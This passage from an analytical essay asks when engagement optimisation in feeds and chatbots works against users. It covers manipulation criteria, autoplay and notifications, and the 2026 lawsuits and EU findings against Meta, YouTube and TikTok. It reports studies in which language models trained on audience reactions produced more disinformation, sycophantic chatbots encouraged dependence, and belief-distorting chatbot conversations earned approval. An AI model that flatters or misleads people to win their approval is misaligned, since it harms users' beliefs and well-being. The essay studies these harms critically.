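| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In the paper, training raised the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, a 188.6% increase, though most of its posts were still accurate. The same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts but raised the share encouraging unsafe behaviour from 0.98% to 1.37%. Winning over an audience often, but not always, went together with misleading it, which fits the earlier calculation about value and temptation.

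El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. The gain in sales appeal therefore wasn't just an artefact of the simulated audience. They didn't run a similar test for posts or campaign statements. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article about the paper, points out that a handful of simulated personas is a poor substitute for a large audience.

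### What people approve of and what happens to them

Research on real users shows a gap between which chatbot people choose and how well it serves them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. This group tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objective advice.

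In a separate three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of these chatbots or to none. Those with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions at the end than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, but random assignment makes it better evidence of harm than most surveys of chatbot users.

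Agreeable answers may be good for business too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had used a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. This result measures only intentions, but if people act on them, a chatbot company that wants people to return has a conflict of interest that correcting a faulty reward signal won't remove.

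Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). Severe cases were rare. The most common type, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

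Ratings fell when people recognised the harm. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Conversations showing this kind of harm got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs, and often acted on them. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories in the sixth section, wouldn't have complained either. Approval is therefore least useful as a proxy when the harm is a false belief.

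Evidence about companion chatbots is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used a companion more at the start also used it more later, and that this continued use was associated with lower well-being. The estimated effects were tiny, between −0.02 and −0.03, and people may have turned to their companions more because their lives were getting worse.

### Lessons in both directions

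The research on language models suggests that platforms should test for harm to small groups, because average satisfaction can hide it. Suppose a change raises satisfaction by 0.05 points for 98% of users and lowers it by 1 point for the other 2%. The average rises by about 0.03, so the change would pass an ordinary A/B test. A company looking only at the average would have no reason to find out who was in the 2%.

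After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Platforms have more experience with slow effects. Facebook's test of removing quality penalties suggests that OpenAI's approach may take patience, because the damage took more than a month to show.

A bad objective may do more harm in a language model than in a feed. A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a language model can write whatever would please a particular person at that moment. The model has far more options, so it is more likely to find an extreme one that scores well on the objective but serves the person badly.

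The language models in El and Zou's experiment acted as creators rather than as a feed. Political parties took months to report that Facebook's new ranking formula rewarded attacks. If creators start training language models on audience reactions, their posts could adapt to a new formula much faster, before the company has finished testing it.

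## When is optimisation against people, and when only indifferent to them?

A feed can serve people badly without working against them. "Against" can mean at least four things, and the evidence is much better for the weaker meanings than for the stronger ones. Take again the woman who plans to be asleep by eleven and is still watching videos at one.

- Neglect: the app's objective leaves her plan out. It counts the minutes she watches, and her bedtime plays no part in it.
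- Conflict: pursuing the objective further sets her plan back. The better the app gets at raising viewing, the later she goes to sleep.
- Exploitation: defeating or bypassing her plan is a means to the objective. For instance, the app detects that she is about to stop and shows her the kind of video that has kept her watching at such moments before.
- Hostility: defeating her plan is the objective. The app would keep her awake even if it gained no viewing by doing so.

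That an objective leaves out people's preferences is, alone, a weak criticism, because every objective leaves out nearly everything. A thermostat's target, for example, leaves out the gas bill. The omission doesn't imply conflict either, so a feed can leave out people's preferences and still satisfy them fairly well. In the previous section's calculation, ranking by engagement did worse than choosing at random only if tempting posts tended to be much less valuable than others.

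Conflict and exploitation are harder to tell apart, since the woman is equally tired in both cases. They differ in whether the system's behaviour depends on her trying to stop. If the app shows gripping videos all evening and one happens to come up at five to eleven, her plan fails, but the app would have done the same if she had never made one. If the app changes what it shows when she is about to leave, overcoming her plan is part of how it keeps her watching. An engineer with the right records could look for such a change, but would also have to rule out the innocent explanation that she was bored and the app found her something better.

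### Four posts

Hostility is the easiest of the four to test for. Suppose we compare three systems that can each show a user any of the same four posts. One maximises engagement, one serves her reflective preferences, and one is designed to frustrate those preferences.

| Post | Engagement maximiser | Preference server | Preference minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging and valued: a friend's wedding photographs | Shows | Shows | Hides |
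| Engaging and regretted: a furious row between strangers | Shows | Hides | Shows |
| Dull and valued: a reminder about flu shots | Hides | Shows | Hides |
| Dull and regretted: a tedious video that wastes a minute | Hides | Hides | Shows |

Critics usually point to posts like the furious row, but both the engagement maximiser and the preference minimiser would show it, so it can't tell them apart. The wedding photographs and the tedious video can. (Signed goal-directedness, from the third section, draws much the same line between missing a target and running away from it.)

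A feed is optimised against people if it shows them posts they regret seeing more often than equally engaging posts they value. A system that maximised only engagement would rank the two equally. A few tedious videos don't prove that a feed is optimised against people, because ranking systems predict individual reactions badly and show people plenty of posts that bore them.

Real feeds seem to maximise engagement while making some allowance for what people value. X's published code heavily penalises posts that the viewer is likely to report, which a preference minimiser would promote. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly above a chronological feed, which would be surprising if the system were built to displease them. The closest evidence of a hostile pattern comes from Epstein and colleagues, who found that X's algorithm tended to favour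 posts expressing values that Democrats ranked low. But they suspect the weight X gives to replies causes this, which would make it a side effect of pursuing engagement.

European regulators also portray TikTok's feed as maximising engagement. The European Commission's November 2026 announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that the system treats repeatedly watching weight-loss videos as "positive signs of interest".

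An investigator can't tell from the four posts alone whether a feed exploits people. A system that merely neglects people's wishes could show the same posts as one that gets its results by defeating those wishes, so the investigator also has to find out how the system produces engagement.

### When does influence become manipulation?

Getting a result by defeating or bypassing someone's wishes is usually called manipulation, though philosophers disagree about how to define it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that the definitions draw on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

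Incentive has much the same meaning as in the eighth section, where a system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so helps it achieve its objective. A recommender that maximises engagement might steer a user into a long video series, which she finishes because she has already spent so many hours on it rather than out of interest. Carroll and colleagues also note that platforms moved towards long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, but that this may lead to slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

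Intent separates a system that reliably acts on its incentive from one that does so by accident, perhaps while trying out posts at random. The paper counts a system as intending a behaviour if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require the software to have a mind. One definition it reviews, by Henry Ashton, borrows from criminal law. Under it, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

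We can apply this to the app at five to eleven, which could have shown a different video, records whether she stays, and scores higher when she does. Foresight is harder to establish, because the ranking model may predict that she will watch the next video without representing that she had planned to stop. It would then intend her to keep watching but not intend to defeat her plan.

Foresight is easier to show in a company, because its staff write things down. The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower bar for human manipulators, requiring only that they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how. By her standard, managers would be manipulating viewers if they demanded more viewing and didn't care whether it came from better videos or from wearing people down.

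Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced. This doesn't cover the woman with the bedtime, who may know that the app is designed to keep her watching and wish that it weren't. Carroll and colleagues take coercion to mean leaving a person only one acceptable choice, and she isn't being coerced in that sense because she can put the phone down. Her problem is weakness of will, which a company can exploit openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against relying on it in every case.

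Under one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. Whether a feed harms its users may therefore depend on whether it is compared with random posts, chronological order, a competitor's feed or no app at all. Some influence does good even though it bypasses deliberation. For example, many more people register as organ donors when the form makes donation the default, largely because changing a default takes effort.

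Feeds meet some of these criteria more clearly than others. The incentive exists, at least for systems that optimise over long periods. Some users come to harm by their own standards, and few people know how a ranking system works. Intent is plausible for companies but unproven for the ranking systems themselves. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have had to push clickbait and angry posts down their feeds, and treat this as some evidence that real systems have learned simple forms of manipulation. The evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, competition among the people who post could produce the same pattern.

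They suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, taking the answer into account, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. This would reveal wishes that people hold both before and after using a service, the kind of preference settled on in the sixth section. The company would still have a reason to prefer a different answer.

### Autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications

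Some of the best candidates for exploitation don't involve prediction. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objects to autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll, which removes the end of the page. It says that constantly rewarding people with new videos puts the brain into "autopilot mode" and may reduce self-control, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

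Autoplay could raise viewing by bypassing the viewer's decision to continue. In a made-up example, 100 people reach the end of a video. If they have to press a button to watch another, 60 do and 40 stop. With autoplay, the same 60 continue, and so do 15 of the 40. Autoplay saves the 60 a tap, which is a convenience, but all the additional viewing comes from the 15 who would have stopped if they had been asked to decide.

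Autoplay doesn't necessarily work against all 15. Perhaps five are glad they saw the next video and ten wish they had gone to bed. The company could find out by asking people whether they want autoplay, both before and after they use it. The number who leave it switched on is poor evidence of what they want, since most people keep the default setting.

A notification that a friend has replied tells the user something she probably wants to know. One sent because she hasn't opened the app since Tuesday may be an attempt to reverse her decision to stay away. Instagram's method from the fifth section, choosing notifications by how much difference each would make, doesn't separate the two kinds. A notification makes the most difference to someone who wouldn't otherwise have opened the app. Some of these people had forgotten about it and others had decided to stay away, and a system that predicts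 only the extra visits doesn't distinguish between them.

### What happens when users push back?

If a feed only fails to account for what someone wants, feedback should help. Most platforms offer a button for this, such as "not interested". *Compass* reviews earlier research and reports that few people use these buttons, and that those who do find it hard to tell whether anything has changed. It also cites work suggesting that negative feedback has only a limited effect on YouTube. Some users resort to tricks, such as deliberately rewatching a video to signal that they like it.

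Compass is a browser extension that automates these tricks on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. A user writes down what she wants to see more of, such as scientific facts, and what she wants to avoid. If fewer than 6% of the videos in her feed over the past 48 hours match a topic she wants more of, Compass searches for videos on that topic, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender system treats these plays and likes as hers and adjusts its recommendations. Compass also inserts some videos directly into her feed and deletes unwanted ones before she sees them.

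The researchers compared eight people using Compass with seven using a simpler version, which simulated engagement once for each new request and again only if the user pressed a button. Over ten days, 49.3% of the videos in the Compass feeds matched what people had asked for, compared with 20.3% in the simpler version's feeds. Compass ran an average of 21.5 simulations per person, while the simpler version ran 5.9. People with the simpler version pressed the button fewer than twice on average, and one forgot that the system existed.

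The study was small, and most participants were people the researchers knew or had heard of through friends. Compass also inserted 107 videos directly, so YouTube's recommender can't account for the whole difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with hostility. A system optimised to frustrate people would not start showing them science videos because they seemed to like them. The recommender seems to give people what they ask for when the request looks like engagement. That fits neglect very well, because users' stated wishes reach the system only after Compass has translated them into fake viewing.

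A company's decision to leave a weak control in place may be evidence that it is optimising against its users. The European Commission complains that people can easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools, and its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes the same complaint about Meta's tools, including those that are on by default for teenagers. Firmer limits reduced use in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. A company that knew this and still offered only a reminder would be keeping its viewing figures up at the expense of its users' own plans. But it might also believe that customers would resent being locked out, so the weak tool doesn't settle the question by itself.

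### A newspaper, a casino and a fitness coach

If ignoring people's wishes counted as optimising against them, almost every business would be optimising against its customers. A bakery, for example, sets sales targets without considering its customers' diets. Critics of the attention economy therefore need to explain why a feed differs from other things that compete for people's time and money.

A newspaper also sells attention to advertisers, and its editors write headlines to attract readers. But an edition ends, and the front page doesn't change when a particular reader is about to put it down. She can also decide whether to renew her subscription at a calm moment. This looks like neglect, perhaps with some conflict. But the same newspaper can also use the "roach motel" subscriptions that Carroll and colleagues mention, which are very easy to start and much harder to cancel. A publisher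 that relies on these earns money from people who have already decided to leave.

Exploitation doesn't require personalisation or fast learning. Suppose a visitor to a casino decides to lose no more than $100, and the casino has put a cash machine next to the tables so that people like him will exceed the limits they set for themselves. The casino is exploiting these visitors, even though the machine is the same for everyone and doesn't learn anything about them.

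A good fitness coach tailors his approach to each client, learns quickly and deliberately overcomes the client's wishes. When she wants to stop after 15 press-ups, he talks her into 20. Few people would say that he is working against her, because she hired him to do this and is glad of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises in order to change what students believe. But if the coach's client told him she was giving up for good, and he kept sending messages designed to make her feel guilty so that he could go on charging her, more people would say he was working against her.

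Optimisation is against people, rather than indifferent to them, when the business gains by defeating wishes they hold both before and after using the product. Personalisation, fast learning by the system and difficulty in leaving affect how much damage the optimisation can do.

Personalisation lets a system find a weakness that only one person has. It also makes exploitation harder to prove. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that courts often ask how a reasonable person would react to an advert. That question is hard to apply to a message aimed at one person at a particular time of day, and the company may not be able to recover what it showed that person.

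A company that runs a feed can learn within weeks what a casino operator might take years to notice. If people can't easily leave, the main check on either business is gone. A reader who dislikes a newspaper can buy another, but leaving Instagram is hard for a student whose friends all use it. None of these factors is decisive on its own. Leaving TikTok for the evening is physically easier than walking out of a casino, and many people still fail to do it.

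By this test, the major apps fall between the newspaper and the casino. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 31% of use came from people failing to stick to their plans, so if advertising revenue rises with time spent, a substantial part of it may depend on those failures. That alone doesn't establish exploitation, since a bakery also earns money from people who are breaking their diets. Critics need evidence that a company chose a feature because it gets people to break their plans, and internal targets for time spent are only suggestive.

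### What the law asks

The three most prominent legal actions of 2026 concern care, risk and honesty, and none requires proof that a company wanted to harm its users.

In March, a Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta and YouTube. It found that Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and failed to warn users adequately (Superior Court of California, *Verdict Form — Meta*, 2026). The jurors answered the same questions about negligence for YouTube (Superior Court of California, *Verdict Form — YouTube*, 2026).

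US law (Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act) generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers attacked the platforms' design. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, they targeted infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the algorithmic amplification of posts. The lawyers argued that the companies had deliberately engineered these features to maximise engagement at the expense of safety, but the jury could find negligence without deciding that the companies had done so deliberately.

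In the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, jurors agreed that there was clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which is California's standard for punitive damages, according to Daily Journal. This finding doesn't establish that either company intended harm. The form puts all three in a single question, so it doesn't show which the jurors found, and California's definition of malice also covers despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, even if nobody intended to injure them. A judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies appealed in July.

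The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission found in February that TikTok had probably failed to do this for its addictive design, and it reached the same view of Meta in July. In November it extended its findings against TikTok to cover "rabbit holes". It says that both companies disregarded information about how much time minors spend on their apps at night. A company could break these rules even if it meant well, by not looking hard enough at the consequences. All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still reply. A final decision against either could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

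The trial of the states' case against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August and lasted about a week. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) summarises the states' claims that Meta misled the public about the dangers of its platforms and illegally collected data from children under 13. Meta said it had acted reasonably and lawfully. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the judge approved Meta's settlement with 29 states on 26 August. To do so, she had to decide whether the agreement was fair, reasonable and lawful, not whether the accusations were true.

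The settlement's terms bear more directly on exploitation than the legal claims do. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s and a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also block notifications to them at night and during school hours by default, and offer them a feed without personalisation. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This is a sensible answer to the fish farmers' problem in the fourth section, because Meta has to accept the stricter rules only if its rivals do.

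The companies and some outside critics dispute that these products are addictive, or that the law covers them if they are. Much of the argument in Los Angeles was about whether the platforms' design injured the plaintiff or whether factors in her own life did, according to a lawyer's analysis (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Both can be true, because the law requires the design to be a substantial factor, not the only one. A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that the Commission's February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (*EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, Euronews, 2026). *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes the legal basis of the finding against Meta as contestable.

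The critics have a point about the word "addiction". Many people in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues reduced their use with a timer they had set themselves, which suggests a common self-control problem more than a disease. But exploitation and conflict don't require addiction. An app that makes money by keeping someone up past her bedtime twice a month interferes with her plans, even though she isn't addicted.

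Purpose does matter under some other laws, but usually the purpose is to manipulate rather than to harm. The EU AI Act bans certain "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes that an AI system can meet this condition if it systematically uses manipulation to bring about some outcome, even if it doesn't reason as a person would. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent, though Carroll and colleagues note that courts still treat it as important evidence. Under financial regulation, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.
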